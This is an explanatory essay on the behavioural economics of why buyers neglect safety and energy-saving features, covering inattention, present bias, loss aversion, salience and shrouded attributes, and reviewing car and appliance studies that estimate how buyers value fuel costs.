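*Neglecting Disaster* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2004) suggests a threshold that involves no irrationality. In its model, people maximise expected utility but must spend time or effort to learn the true probability of a rare event. The $300 feature would leave the buyer $100 better off on average if the risk is 1 in 10,000, but would waste his money if the risk is 1 in a million. If finding out would take $120 worth of his time, he does better to ignore the feature. He behaves like someone who rounds small risks to zero, but trustworthy information about the risk would change his mind if it were easy to get.

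### Paying now for protection later

A safety feature usually costs money on the day of purchase and protects the buyer for years afterwards. A high discount rate is not a mistake if it reflects what the buyer could otherwise do with the money. Present bias, by contrast, is an extra discount on everything that is not immediate, whether it arrives next month or in ten years.

Economists usually model present bias with two numbers. Delta (δ) is an ordinary discount factor that applies again for each period of waiting. Beta (β) applies once to everything after the present. Someone with a β of 1 has no present bias.

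For the feature worth $50 a year for ten years, a buyer who discounts at 16 percent would pay about $240. A buyer who discounts at 4 percent would value the same benefits at about $400, but if her β is 0.6, she would also pay only about $240. Neither would buy the feature at $300.

If a seller asks them today to commit to buying it in a year, the buyer with the high discount rate still refuses, because the wait shrinks the cost and the benefits in the same proportion. The present-biased buyer agrees, but will want to change her mind when the year is up. She agrees today because the cost is now in the future too, so β applies to both sides and cancels, and she compares a cost of $300 with benefits of $400.

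Present bias can also stop a purchase that the buyer intends to make. Schleich, Gassmann and colleagues (2018), in *A large-scale test of the effects of time discounting, risk aversion*, cite an argument by the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin that naive people, who do not foresee their own present bias, put off tasks with immediate costs. Suppose that fitting a smoke alarm takes $10 worth of effort, and that each month of delay adds $2 worth of risk. For someone with a β of 0.7, fitting it today costs $10, while fitting it next month costs 0.7 times $12, or $8.40. She decides to wait, and a month later she makes the same calculation and puts it off again.

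Delay matters more for some kinds of safety than for others. A smoke alarm protects a household from the day it is installed, even though any single fire is probably years away. The benefit of avoiding a material that causes illness after 30 years lies entirely in the distant future, so both ordinary discounting and present bias lead buyers to value it less.

### Tests on households

If loss aversion explains why people pass up energy savings, people who are more loss-averse should own fewer energy-saving products. Heutel (2017), in *Prospect Theory and Energy Efficiency*, tested this in an online survey of 2,045 American adults. He estimated each person's loss aversion, curvature and probability weighting from the points at which they switched between lotteries in three series of choices. He compared these estimates with ten outcomes, including whether people had efficient light bulbs, had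 replaced their air conditioning or owned an alternative-fuel vehicle.

More loss-averse people tended to own less of this equipment. The relationship was negative for seven of the ten outcomes, about zero for two, and positive but insignificant for one. People who were one standard deviation more loss-averse were 1.5 percentage points less likely to own an alternative-fuel vehicle, which 12.6 percent of respondents had. For efficient light bulbs, the difference was 2.3 points, compared with an average of 54 percent.

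This evidence is weak because only three of the ten relationships were statistically significant, even at the lenient 10 percent level. One in ten would be expected by chance if the outcomes were independent and loss aversion had no effect. Heutel reported that none of them survives a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold as the number of tests grows, though he considered that correction too strict here. The vehicle category also included flex-fuel cars, which can run on ethanol and do not necessarily cost less to fuel.

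The measure of loss aversion also has problems. About half the respondents never switched lotteries within a given series, so Heutel had to assign them a value at the edge of the scale. The lotteries with losses were also hypothetical. On average, respondents weighted losses 3.51 times as heavily as gains, but the median was only 1.61, which would be low enough for someone to accept the $1,000 fuel-saving offer. As a check, Heutel asked people whether they would exchange one hypothetical water heater for another, then asked again with the heaters swapped. Nineteen percent kept the current heater both times, which suggests loss aversion, but this was unrelated to their lottery scores.

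Probability weighting had no consistent relationship with the purchases. Heutel's model roughly predicts this, since overweighting a small chance encourages long-shot investments and discourages nearly safe ones. Present bias and ordinary discounting, which he measured with choices such as $29 today or $30 in a month, had no consistent relationship with the purchases either.

Schleich and colleagues used a much larger sample, with more than 15,000 observations from eight European Union countries. They studied cheap purchases (LED bulbs), medium-priced ones (appliances) and expensive ones (home renovation), and estimated risk aversion, loss aversion, discounting and present bias together. They found some evidence that loss-averse, risk-averse and impatient people are less likely to adopt energy-efficient technology, but the size and significance of some results changed when they controlled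 for other household characteristics.

The results for present bias are even less settled. The abstract of the study's 2018 version reported that present-biased people were less likely to adopt efficient technology and called the evidence on loss aversion weak. The abstract of the 2019 revision does not mention an effect of present bias. Schleich and colleagues also describe the earlier research as inconclusive. One American study linked present bias to driving a less fuel-efficient car and living in a less insulated home, while Allcott and Taubinsky found no link with light bulb choice.

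Both surveys are correlational, and neither measured purchases of safety. Loss-averse people may differ from others in age, education, trust in salespeople or the kind of home they rent, and control variables cannot capture every difference. Being short of money may also make people more careful about losses, in which case poverty would explain both the lottery answers and the old air conditioner. Schleich and colleagues add that many such surveys ask what people own instead of what they chose, although tenants may own none of the appliances they use.

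### Risk aversion and tight budgets

Lawrence Goulder, an economist at Stanford University, asked in *Comments on David Greene's "Uncertainty, Loss Aversion, and Markets for Energy Efficiency"* how much of Greene's result ordinary risk aversion could produce without loss aversion. He also asked how confident anyone could be in the parameters Greene had borrowed.

Ordinary risk aversion matters very little in the simple fuel example because the sums are small relative to the buyer's wealth. A buyer with $50,000 and a standard (logarithmic) utility function, for whom an extra dollar is worth half as much once her wealth has doubled, would value an even chance of losing $600 or gaining $1,000 at about $194, only $6 less than its average. Greene (2009) made the same point in a slide presentation, *Uncertainty, Loss Aversion and Markets for Energy Efficiency*, citing the economist Matthew Rabin.

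Greene describes work by Mark Delucchi in which buyers make conservative assumptions about fuel prices, mileage and the life of the car. These assumptions would make a buyer with a discount rate of 5.5 percent appear to have a rate of 19 percent. Such caution is closer to pessimism than to risk aversion in the economist's sense, and it would be hard to distinguish from loss aversion in fuel-economy data.

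Safety purchases could help separate these explanations, because each predicts different behavior. A risk-averse buyer should pay more than the expected loss to avoid a rare disaster. A buyer who makes conservative assumptions should assume a higher chance of an accident, and so also pay more. If the same people refuse both efficient cars and safety features, neither kind of caution explains both refusals, and impatience or a shortage of cash becomes more likely.

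Credit limits are a stronger rival explanation, and Häckel and colleagues list imperfect capital markets among the standard reasons people neglect energy savings. A household that can borrow only on a credit card at 20 percent should value the feature worth $50 a year at about $210, so it is right to refuse to pay $300. A loan at 4 percent would change its decision, but the same loan would also persuade a present-biased buyer by delaying the cost. A successful loan scheme is therefore not evidence that buyers were making a mistake. Heutel controlled for income, which is only a rough guide to who can borrow.

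### Whether a loss-averse refusal is a mistake

The loss-averse car buyer has a valuation ratio of 0.74, but it is debatable whether he undervalues the savings by his own standards. Greene's 2010 paper uses the example of a bet with even odds of winning $150 or losing $100. If people refuse it because they are risk-averse, forcing it on them harms them however it turns out. Greene thought people who refuse it because they are loss-averse might feel better off on average after being made to take it, because their reference point changes once the bet is over and they may then count a $100 loss as only $100. He acknowledged that economists had not reached a consensus on this.

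Goulder disagreed. He recommended treating loss aversion like risk aversion and judging policies by the preferences people have when they choose. He saw no need to regret that buyers depart from expected value, so in his view the car buyer who refuses has made the right choice for himself.

Heutel sided more with Greene, treating loss aversion as something that distorts decisions but doesn't change how people experience the results. He cited a 2016 experiment in which people showed loss aversion when choosing between gambles but not when reporting how they felt about the outcomes. This supports his position, but small laboratory gambles may be a poor guide to how someone feels about a bad car purchase five years later.

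This dispute matters less for safety, because a certain payment and a rare accident are both losses, so loss aversion mostly cancels out when buyers choose between them. Ignoring a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident is harder to defend as a matter of taste, unless learning about the risk would take more time or money than the information is worth. If a buyer never noticed the risk, we can't infer how much he minds it from his refusal to pay for safety.

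## Why visible features get more weight

Some buyers never consider a risk because their attention is on other features. A shopper can see a heater's colour, size and price, but nothing on the shelf draws attention to what happens if a curtain falls on it. Observable-feature bias is an umbrella term for giving features that are easy to see or compare more weight than their value warrants. It covers several explanations that differ on what would make the shopper consider the risk.

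The simplest account is partial attention: buyers count a hidden feature, but at less than its full value. Take two products at the same price. Product A scores 60 on a visible feature and 70 on a hidden one, while product B scores 45 and 90. B is better, by 135 to 130. A buyer who gives the hidden feature a weight of 0.6 adds them up differently:

A: 60 + 0.6 × 70 = 102

B: 45 + 0.6 × 90 = 99

The buyer chooses A because a weight of 0.6 shrinks B's lead on the hidden feature from 20 points to 12, which is less than A's 15-point lead on the visible one. He would make the same choice at any weight below 0.75. If each point is worth the same amount of money, his valuation ratio is 1 for the visible feature and 0.6 for the hidden one.

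The economist Xavier Gabaix, who has done much to develop this idea, treats inattention as a unifying theme for much of behavioural economics in *Behavioral Inattention* (2019). Taubinsky and Rees-Jones (2018), in *Attention Variation and Welfare*, describe a 2014 model of his in which the weight each person gives a feature is always below 1 and depends on the size of what they ignore. In other theories, each buyer either counts a feature fully or misses it completely.

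### Features that mean little on their own

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) proposed a more specific reason for neglect: people often can't tell whether a figure is good until they have something to compare it with. He asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a used music dictionary. Dictionary A had 10,000 entries and looked new, while B had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. According to Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays on reasoning, students who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for A or $20 for B, while students who saw both offered $19 for A and $27 for B. Without a second dictionary for comparison, few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, though anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad.

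The $4 gap between the groups of students who each saw only one dictionary could easily be chance, but the reversal between seeing the dictionaries separately and side by side was highly significant. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein later reviewed many studies with reversals of this kind. In Hsee (1998), for example, people who saw only one dinner set thought more highly of a set of 24 intact pieces than of a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones.

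Another of the 1996 experiments showed that students gave an obscure figure more weight when they knew its typical range. Hsee had 202 students price CD players. One had distortion of 0.003 percent and held 5 discs, and the other had distortion of 0.01 percent and held 20. All the students knew that lower distortion meant better sound. Hsee told some of them that distortion in most players fell between 0.002 and 0.012 percent. Without this information, students who saw only one player offered more for the 20-disc machine. Students who had it offered more for the better-sounding player, whether they saw one player or both.

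Many safety figures are hard to judge on their own, like the distortion rating. A customer who learns that an AI model refused 96 percent of harmful requests in a test can't tell whether that is good, but she can see how well the model writes. Evaluability predicts that she will undervalue the refusal rate when she looks at one model and give it more weight when she compares two, although she has learned nothing new about the first.

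Explaining one feature can also make buyers give less weight to another. Hsee showed students one or both of two televisions, one rated 90 for picture clarity and 9 for warranty, the other rated 40 and 18, without saying what either scale meant. Students offered more for the one with the clearer picture, though the gap was not significant among those who saw only one television. When he explained that the warranty rating was in months, students who saw only one television leaned towards the longer warranty, while those who saw both still preferred the clearer picture.

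All of these prices were hypothetical, and the participants were students who received a candy bar, a small payment or nothing. Judging products side by side is also not always better than judging them separately, because a shopper who compares two distortion figures may pay for a difference she would never hear at home.

### Features that stand out

*Salience and Consumer Choice* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2013) presents a theory in which buyers give too much weight to whatever stands out. An attribute is salient when a product's level of it is far from the average among the options. Suppose one lock has a security score of 100 and costs $100, while another scores 120 and costs $150. Each price is 20 percent away from the $125 average, but each score is only about 9 percent away from the average of 110. Price stands out, so buyers lean towards the cheaper lock. If the more expensive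 lock scored 200, security would stand out and buyers would lean towards that lock instead.

In both cases, buyers lean towards the lock with more security per dollar, as salience theory predicts. Unlike partial attention, salience can make buyers overvalue safety as well as undervalue it, and the same person may overvalue it in one shop and undervalue it in the next. The theory also implies that buyers will give safety little weight when all the products on offer are about equally safe, even if all are dangerous. Bordalo and his colleagues use the theory to explain why people choose insurance with low deductibles, and why demand shifts towards low-quality goods when every price in a category rises.

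### Why rivals may not expose a hidden flaw

Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, showed why a firm may not profit by pointing out an overlooked drawback that its rivals' products have and its own does not, even with many competitors and free advertising. A shrouded attribute is one that a firm hides even though it could reveal it at almost no cost, such as the price of printer ink. They cite a survey in which only 3 percent of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the machine.

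In their example, a hotel room costs $100 to supply. Guests don't think about extras when they book, and then spend $20 on things like parking and phone calls, which cost the hotel nothing. Competition drives the hotel's income down to its costs, so it advertises the room at $80. A rival called Transparent charges $100, makes its extras free and warns the public about the other hotel's charges.

A guest who hears the warning knows to avoid the extras. She brings a mobile phone and takes a taxi, an inconvenience equivalent to losing $10. The first hotel therefore costs her $90 in total and Transparent costs $100, so she stays at the first hotel. Transparent's campaign has saved her $10 but won no customers. The first hotel has no reason to educate her either, because guests who avoid the extras spend less there. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

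The example starts with every guest unaware, but hiding can survive with fewer. If 80 percent are unaware, extras bring in $16 per guest on average, and competition sets the room price at $84. Avoiding the extras costs an informed guest $10 in inconvenience, so her total is $94, still less than at Transparent. If only 40 percent are unaware, the room costs $92, her total is $102, and she chooses Transparent. Hiding can survive only when more than 50 percent of buyers are unaware, which is the $10 cost of avoiding the extras divided by their $20 price. Below that share, firms show their prices, and in this example they cut the extras to $10, where nobody has a reason to avoid them.

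The same comparison applies to a dangerous product, although Gabaix and Laibson modelled hidden prices. Suppose a safe heater sells for $100, and another maker saves $20 by leaving out the automatic cut-off and sells its heater for $80. An owner who does not know about the flaw bears an expected harm of $30. An owner who knows about it unplugs the heater every night, a nuisance worth $10, so her total cost is $90. That is still less than $100, so the maker of the safe heater gains nothing by warning her. But if the flaw is a battery that may catch fire at any time, she cannot work around it. The cheap heater then costs her $110, including the expected harm, and she switches to the safe one. Competition is most likely to expose dangers that owners cannot avoid by being careful, provided buyers believe the warning.

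Other forces can also end the hiding. Firms advertise their extras when customers have different tastes and want to find the right match. Magazines such as *Consumer Reports* inform buyers directly, though Gabaix and Laibson note that non-profit publishers may lack money and commercial ones may have reasons to give bad advice. Customers also learn from experience. One study Gabaix and Laibson cite found that bank customers paid fewer add-on fees the longer they had held their accounts. Fees appear on monthly statements, however, while rare failures give customers few chances to learn.

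Sellers tend to keep drawbacks hidden for longer when advertising costs money, or when a warning puts people off the whole category. Someone who learns that a $50 printer will need more than $500 of ink may decide not to buy any printer, in which case no seller gains from the warning.

### When ignoring a feature is sensible

James Sallee, the economist behind the used-car study, offers a rival explanation in *Rational Inattention and Energy Efficiency* (2013). Much as in Kunreuther and Pauly's account of neglected disasters, nobody makes a mistake. In his model, a buyer starts with a free, rough guess about each car's fuel costs that is right on average. He learns the true costs only if the loss he expects from relying on the guess outweighs the effort of checking.

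Suppose the buyer choosing between products A and B in the earlier example knows that one scores 70 on the hidden feature and the other 90, but not which. His best guess for each is 80, so A looks better, by 140 to 125. If he checks, he has an even chance of confirming that A is better and an even chance of finding that B is better by 5 points, so checking is worth 2.5 points to him on average. If a point is worth $10, he should check only if it costs him less than $25. If it costs more, choosing A without checking is not a bias, even if B turns out to be better.

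Sallee's model predicts that people give a hidden feature more attention when it varies more. If the hidden scores were 50 and 110, checking them would be worth $225. The model also predicts less attention when the products differ a lot in other ways. If A led by more than 20 points on the visible feature, nothing the buyer could learn about hidden scores of 70 and 90 would change his choice.

Sallee simulated how much car buyers lose by choosing with incomplete information about fuel costs, and got an average of $100 to $300 per vehicle. He argued that learning the full cost could plausibly take time and effort worth more than that, but he did not measure it. Even a loss of $100 per car comes to $1.5 billion a year across the American market.

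Even when buyers have good reason to ignore a feature, ignoring it can also keep good products off the market. A carmaker that uses low-friction lubricants and raises the price to cover them may lose sales, because buyers see the higher price but not the lubricant. The same buyers may still know that a small car costs less to run than a large one. Studies that compare broad groups of cars could therefore find that buyers fully value fuel economy, even though carmakers leave out cheap improvements.

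This defence of neglect holds only if the buyer's guess is right on average and he knows roughly how much products differ. Someone who assumes that every heater on sale is safe sees no reason to check, however much is at stake. In *Frictions or Mental Gaps*, Handel and Schwartzstein (2018) distinguish frictions, the time, effort or money it takes to find or use information, from mental gaps, which are wrong beliefs or relevant facts that do not come to mind. They found that most of the highly cited papers in the area simply presume one mechanism.

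### Raising the stakes and giving the facts away

One way to tell the two apart is to raise the stakes. A buyer who skips a check because it isn't worth the trouble should start checking when a mistake would be more serious, while a buyer who has never thought of the feature should keep ignoring it.

Another way to tell saved effort from bias is to present the information in a form that takes no effort to use. Buyers who were only saving effort should then give the feature its full weight, so continued neglect looks like a bias. A strong response is harder to interpret, because buyers who had never thought of the feature will respond too. In one experiment that Gabaix and Laibson cite, business students avoided investment funds with high fees only when the researchers set out the fees explicitly. The students may have found the fees tedious to look up, or they may never have thought about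 them. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2015) point out in *Memory, Attention and Choice* that buyers can also overreact to a newly revealed fact because it has just caught their attention.

Taubinsky and Rees-Jones used American sales taxes, which shops usually add at the till, to test how stakes affect attention. They recruited 2,998 people who roughly matched the adult population in income, age and gender. Each had a $20 budget and chose whether to buy household products such as cleaning supplies, and the researchers shipped what they bought. Participants faced no tax, the usual tax in their city, or three times that tax. The researchers measured attention as the amount by which the tax lowered the highest price a person would accept, divided by the tax.

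Shoppers gave ordinary taxes an average weight of 0.25. An 8 percent tax adds 80 cents to a $10 product, so it lowered the highest price they would accept by only 20 cents. When the tax on that product tripled to $2.40, the weight rose to just under 0.5, and the tax lowered that price by almost $1.20. People were also more likely to underreact to taxes on products under $5 than on more expensive ones.

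Both results fit sensible neglect. A shopper who would pay up to $12 for the $10 product loses nothing by ignoring an 80-cent tax, because she would buy it anyway. If she ignores a $2.40 tax, she pays $12.40 for something worth $12 to her. The results also fit Gabaix's 2014 model, in which attention depends on the size of the tax. They count against any theory in which the weight shoppers give a tax is fixed.

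Morrison and Taubinsky (2023), in *Rules of Thumb and Attention Elasticities*, followed the same people as their taxes changed in a similar shopping experiment. Some people consistently underreacted and others consistently overreacted, which a weight that is always below 1 cannot explain. Higher stakes reduced both errors. Morrison and Taubinsky concluded that these results were consistent with people using different rules of thumb when little is at stake and making a mental effort when there is more.

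Not every experiment has found this effect. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones cite one in which people underreacted to complicated income tax changes by about the same amount whether the change was large or small. Another found no significant difference in attention between an 8 percent and a 22 percent sales tax, though its margin of error was wide enough to include an effect as large as the one Taubinsky and Rees-Jones found.

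Higher stakes may also do less to draw buyers' attention to safety than to taxes. Every shopper pays a sales tax, so tripling it triples a certain cost. But tripling the damage from an accident with a 1 in 10,000 chance makes no difference to a buyer who treats that chance as zero.

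## What energy-efficiency purchases show

Fuel costs are harder to predict than sales taxes but easier to predict than accidents. Every driver pays them, but over many years, and buyers don't know exactly how far they will drive or what petrol will cost. Economists can still convert those future bills into one sum and compare it with the price of the car, which makes energy the best-measured case of possible undervaluation.

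The energy-efficiency gap is the claimed shortfall in purchases of energy-saving products. In the narrow sense, it covers products that would pay for themselves but that people do not buy. Gillingham and Palmer (2013) note in *Bridging the Energy Efficiency Gap* that some writers use the term for any shortfall from what would be best for society, which mixes buyers' mistakes with harm to other people.

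Even the narrow gap could be large. Gillingham and Palmer cite a McKinsey estimate that better equipment and appliances could cut greenhouse gas emissions by 835 million tonnes in 2030 and still save more than $45 billion. Many economists distrust such figures, because households that pass up savings this large may know of a cost that the consultants missed.

### What better fuel economy is worth

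To value fuel savings, researchers first work out what each car will cost to run. Allcott and Wozny (2012), in *Gasoline Prices, Fuel Economy, and the Energy Paradox*, calculate a car's lifetime fuel cost, G, by adding up this amount for every year y that the car might last:

δ^y × g × m × s ÷ f

Here g is the expected price of a gallon of petrol in that year, m is the number of miles driven, s is the chance that the car is still on the road, and f is its fuel economy in miles per gallon. The discount factor δ is 1 ÷ 1.06 at a discount rate of 6 percent. The savings from a more economical car are the difference between its G and the other car's.

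Suppose a buyer is choosing between two used cars, one that gets 20 miles per gallon and one that gets 25. She drives 12,000 miles a year, petrol costs $3 a gallon, and either car will last seven more years. The first car uses 600 gallons a year and the second 480, so the second saves her 120 gallons, or $360, a year. Over seven years that comes to $2,520, which is worth about $2,010 today at a discount rate of 6 percent.

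If she will pay up to $1,500 extra for the economical car, her valuation ratio is 0.75. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps her offer at $1,500.

| Assumption changed | Value of the fuel savings | Valuation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2,010 | 0.75 |
| Discount rate of 0 percent | $2,520 | 0.60 |
| Discount rate of 15 percent | $1,500 | 1.00 |
| 8,000 miles a year | $1,340 | 1.12 |
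| Petrol at $2.50 a gallon | $1,675 | 0.90 |
| Car lasts ten more years | $2,650 | 0.57 |

The buyer makes the same offer in every row, yet she could be undervaluing fuel economy by 43 percent or overvaluing it by 12 percent. She probably knows her own mileage better than any researcher does.

Researchers often report an implied discount rate instead of a ratio. This is the rate at which the present value of the savings equals what the buyer will pay for them. For the buyer in the table it is 15 percent, which describes the same purchase as a ratio of 0.75 at a 6 percent discount rate. A high implied rate does not show that the buyer is impatient. Allcott and Wozny point out that short time horizons, wrong beliefs and inattention would also produce one, so they prefer to speak of undervaluation.

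### Air conditioners in the 1970s

Hausman's 1979 study of air conditioners started this line of research. From the models households chose, he estimated that they traded purchase price against electricity bills at an implied discount rate of 15 to 25 percent a year. For an air conditioner that lasts ten years, a buyer with a 15 percent rate would pay about 68 percent of what the electricity savings are worth at a 6 percent rate, and a buyer with a 25 percent rate would pay about 49 percent.

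Hausman thought the result would not surprise most economists. In a passage that Allcott quotes, he wrote that many of them, at least since Arthur Pigou, had commented on a "defective telescopic faculty", a poor ability to see into the future. He suggested that policies leading people to buy more efficient equipment might narrow the difference.

His method compared different products on sale at the same time, so, as with the economy rental car, a product may lack comforts that don't appear in the data. Allcott and Wozny found that list prices were about $30,000 for cars that get 15 miles per gallon and about $11,000 for cars that get 30. Buyers pay more for the less efficient cars because those tend to be bigger and more powerful. Some studies that tried to separate those features from fuel economy produced estimates implying that buyers dislike saving fuel.

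### How car prices respond to petrol prices

Later studies avoid this problem by following the same car models over time. When petrol becomes more expensive, an inefficient car costs more to run, although its size and power have not changed. If buyers count future fuel costs in full, the car's price relative to an efficient one should fall by as much as the gap between their future fuel costs grows.

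In the example above, a $1 rise in the price of petrol adds $120 a year to the difference in running costs. That extra cost is worth about $670 today, so the 20-mile-per-gallon car should lose that much value relative to the other one. For the same pair of cars, Allcott and Wozny calculated from their results that the actual fall would be $506.

Their data covered 86 million sales at American dealerships and wholesale auctions between 1999 and 2008, and their main estimate came from auctions of used cars up to 15 years old. They set the discount rate at 6 percent because 37 percent of used-car buyers in surveys borrowed, at an average of 6.9 percent after inflation, and the rest paid cash that could have earned about 5.8 percent in the stock market. They took buyers' expectations about petrol prices from oil futures, which are contracts for oil delivered at a later date. With these assumptions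 the valuation ratio was 0.76, the same figure Allcott and Wozny (2014) reported in the published version.

The ratio falls to 0.55 if buyers expect today's petrol price to last. This may be the more realistic assumption, because the average respondent in a long-running University of Michigan survey expected real petrol prices to stay the same. Pump prices vary more than futures prices, so buyers who treat today's pump price as a forecast should change their offers more often and by larger amounts than buyers actually did.

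Undervaluation was also much worse for old cars. The ratio was 0.93 for cars one to three years old, 0.64 for those aged four to six, 0.45 for those aged seven to ten and 0.26 for those aged 11 to 15. Allcott and Wozny checked whether they had overestimated how long old cars last or how far people drive them, and thought it unlikely. They also suggested that people who buy old cars may have higher discount rates. If these buyers can borrow only at high interest rates, a low ratio calculated at a 6 percent discount rate is weak evidence that they are making a mistake.

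A ratio of 0.76 matters for policy because undervaluing fuel bills could distort the choice of car several times more than the carbon damage does. Allcott and Wozny put the damage from the carbon in a gallon of petrol at about 18 cents, roughly 5 percent of its price at the time. A buyer who ignores that damage but gives her own fuel bills full weight still takes account of about 95 percent of what petrol costs society, while one who gives those bills only three-quarters of their weight neglects far more.

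Busse, Knittel and Zettelmeyer (2013), in *Are Consumers Myopic?*, studied every new and used car sale from 1999 to mid-2008 at about a fifth of American new-car dealerships. They sorted cars into four equal groups by fuel economy. When petrol rose by $1, the average used car in the most economical group gained $1,945 in value relative to the average in the least economical group. For new cars, the difference was only $354.

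New-car buyers responded to higher petrol prices mainly by changing which cars they bought. The most economical group's share of new-car sales rose by 21.1 percent, and the least economical group's share fell by 27.1 percent. Carmakers and dealers can build or order fewer of the less economical cars, which supports the price of the ones they sell. The supply of used cars is more or less fixed, so a change in what buyers will pay goes almost entirely into the price.

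Busse and colleagues had to assume how sensitive buyers are to price to estimate willingness to pay from new-car prices. When they assumed that a 1 percent price rise cuts sales by 2 percent, comparing the most and least fuel-efficient groups of cars gave an implied discount rate of −4 percent. (A negative rate means that buyers pay more than the total undiscounted savings.) When they assumed that it cuts sales by 5 percent, the rate was 9.8 percent. Across all their comparisons and assumptions, for new and used cars, implied rates ran from −6.8 to 20.9 percent. Most were close to or below the interest rates people pay on car loans, so Busse and colleagues concluded that there was little evidence that buyers were short-sighted.

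Sallee and his co-authors compared used cars that were identical except for their mileage. If two such cars do 25 miles per gallon, a $1-per-gallon rise in petrol prices adds $4,800 to the remaining fuel costs of one with 120,000 miles left and $1,200 to those of one with 30,000 miles left. The difference between the cars' prices should then shrink by $3,600, before discounting, if buyers fully value fuel costs. Auction prices moved about as much as full valuation predicts, though an earlier draft of the study put the movement at 80 to 100 percent of that amount, depending on the discount rate.

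Allcott and Wozny caution that this design tests whether buyers correctly value the difference between a worn car and a less worn one when petrol prices change, whereas policy depends on whether they correctly value the difference between a fuel-efficient model and a less efficient one. A buyer could get the first comparison right and the second wrong.

### Petrol or diesel

European buyers used to have a simpler choice, because carmakers sold most models with either a petrol or a diesel engine. Grigolon, Reynaert and Verboven (2017), in *Consumer valuation of fuel costs and tax policy*, studied new-car sales in seven European countries from 1998 to 2011. Diesel versions cost about 30 percent more on average but used about 20 percent less fuel, and diesel was about 20 cents a litre cheaper than petrol. Comparing two engines in nearly the same car removes much of the problem of unrecorded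 differences between cars.

Grigolon and colleagues estimated that buyers would pay €0.91 for each €1 of fuel savings, at a discount rate of 6 percent over 15 years. The difference from €1 was not statistically significant. Buyers behaved as if they wanted the extra cost back in just under nine years, much longer than the two to four years that carmakers described to Greene. The average loss from buyers' mistakes was €40 a car. The published version, *Consumer Valuation of Fuel Costs and Tax Policy* (Grigolon, Reynaert and Verboven, 2018), describes the undervaluation as "modest".

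Even that may be too strong. Official estimates of how long cars last in Europe run from ten to 15 years, and Grigolon and colleagues chose 15 knowing that it made undervaluation easier to find. With a ten-year life, the same estimate gives a ratio of about 1.2.

### When the rating itself was wrong

The lowest estimate comes from the Hyundai and Kia correction mentioned earlier. Gillingham, Houde and van Benthem (2021), in *Consumer Myopia in Vehicle Purchases*, studied how the prices of affected models changed after the companies lowered the published fuel-economy figures for about 1.6 million vehicles. In their *Online Appendix to Consumer Myopia in Vehicle Purchases*, they describe the correction as by far the largest of its kind in history and the first to cover many models. According to *Consumer Myopia*, a post on the blog Plausibly Exogenous (2024), the original figures were one to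 six miles per gallon too high, and the companies compensated people who had already bought the cars but not later buyers.

The cars' published fuel economy changed but the cars did not, so differences in size, power or comfort cannot explain the fall in price. Using sales from August 2011 to June 2014, Gillingham and colleagues estimated that buyers would pay only $0.16 to $0.39 to avoid $1 of future fuel costs, at a discount rate of 4 percent. They reported that buyers still undervalued fuel costs under a wide range of other assumptions.

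A rough calculation shows why a price cut of nearly $300 is a weak response. Suppose a car's fuel-economy rating is corrected from 30 miles per gallon to 28. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year then needs about 29 more gallons than she thought, which cost $100 if petrol is $3.50 a gallon. Over 15 years, discounted at 4 percent, the extra fuel costs about $1,110. A buyer who asks for a $300 discount has a valuation ratio of 0.27.

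### Why the estimates disagree

The table puts the main estimates together. Busse and colleagues and Hausman reported implied discount rates, which are hard to compare directly with ratios.

| Study | Purchases | What changed or differed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausman | Air conditioners, US, 1970s | Efficiency of competing models | Implied rate of 15 to 25 percent |
| Allcott and Wozny | Used cars, US, 1999–2008 | Expected petrol prices | Ratio of 0.76 at 6 percent |
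| Busse and colleagues | New and used cars, US, 1999–2008 | Current petrol prices | Implied rate of −6.8 to 20.9 percent |
| Sallee and co-authors | Used cars at auction, US | Petrol prices and miles left in the car | Ratio of about 1 |
| Grigolon and colleagues | New cars, Europe, 1998–2011 | Petrol or diesel engine | Ratio of 0.91 at 6 percent |
| Gillingham and colleagues | Hyundai and Kia cars, US, 2011–2014 | Published fuel-economy figures | Ratio of 0.16 to 0.39 at 4 percent |

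The two large American studies of petrol prices found similar behaviour but judged it by different standards, so their conclusions differ more than their findings. Allcott and Wozny's ratio of 0.76 corresponds to an implied discount rate of just under 15 percent. They calculated that Busse and colleagues' results for used cars implied a rate of about 13 percent under the assumptions closest to Allcott and Wozny's. Allcott and Wozny's benchmark was an average cost of money of 6 percent, while Busse and colleagues used the range of loan rates, which ran from 2.8 to 16.9 percent after inflation for the middle 80 percent of used-car buyers who borrowed through a dealer.

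Neither standard is clearly right. A buyer with a 13 percent loan is not making a mistake if she discounts future fuel savings at 13 percent. But most used-car buyers in Allcott and Wozny's surveys paid cash, and few of them could have earned 13 percent on their savings.

The low estimate for Hyundai and Kia is harder to reconcile with the others. Its lower discount rate explains little of the gap, because cutting the rate from 6 to 3 percent lowered Allcott and Wozny's ratio only from 0.76 to 0.67. The age of the cars does not explain it either. Allcott and Wozny found the least undervaluation for the newest cars, and Busse and colleagues generally found lower implied discount rates for new cars than for used ones, yet Gillingham and colleagues found severe undervaluation among buyers of new cars.

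The most plausible explanation is that some differences in fuel cost were easier for buyers to notice than others. A driver who sees petrol go from $3 to $4 can tell without looking up any figures that a pickup truck will cost more to run than a hatchback. The Hyundai and Kia correction changed one number on a label, by an amount that few people could convert into dollars. European buyers had the easiest comparison, since the diesel and petrol versions of a car were sold side by side at different prices. Grigolon and colleagues suggest that this, along with Europe's high fuel prices, may be why their estimate is close to full valuation.

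Attention also seems to vary over time, as theories of rational inattention predict. Allcott and Wozny's ratio rose from 0.76 to 0.85 when they included the rest of 2008, a year when petrol prices spiked, although they warned that the recession might also have affected car prices.

The natural experiment's estimate could be biased in either direction. Some buyers may have known from reviews or friends that the cars used more fuel than advertised, and had already lowered their offers before the correction. In that case, the small price fall understates how much they care about fuel economy. But national news media reported the episode widely, according to the NBER summary. If the episode damaged the companies' reputations, part of the $300 reflects lost trust, and buyers valued fuel economy even less than estimated.

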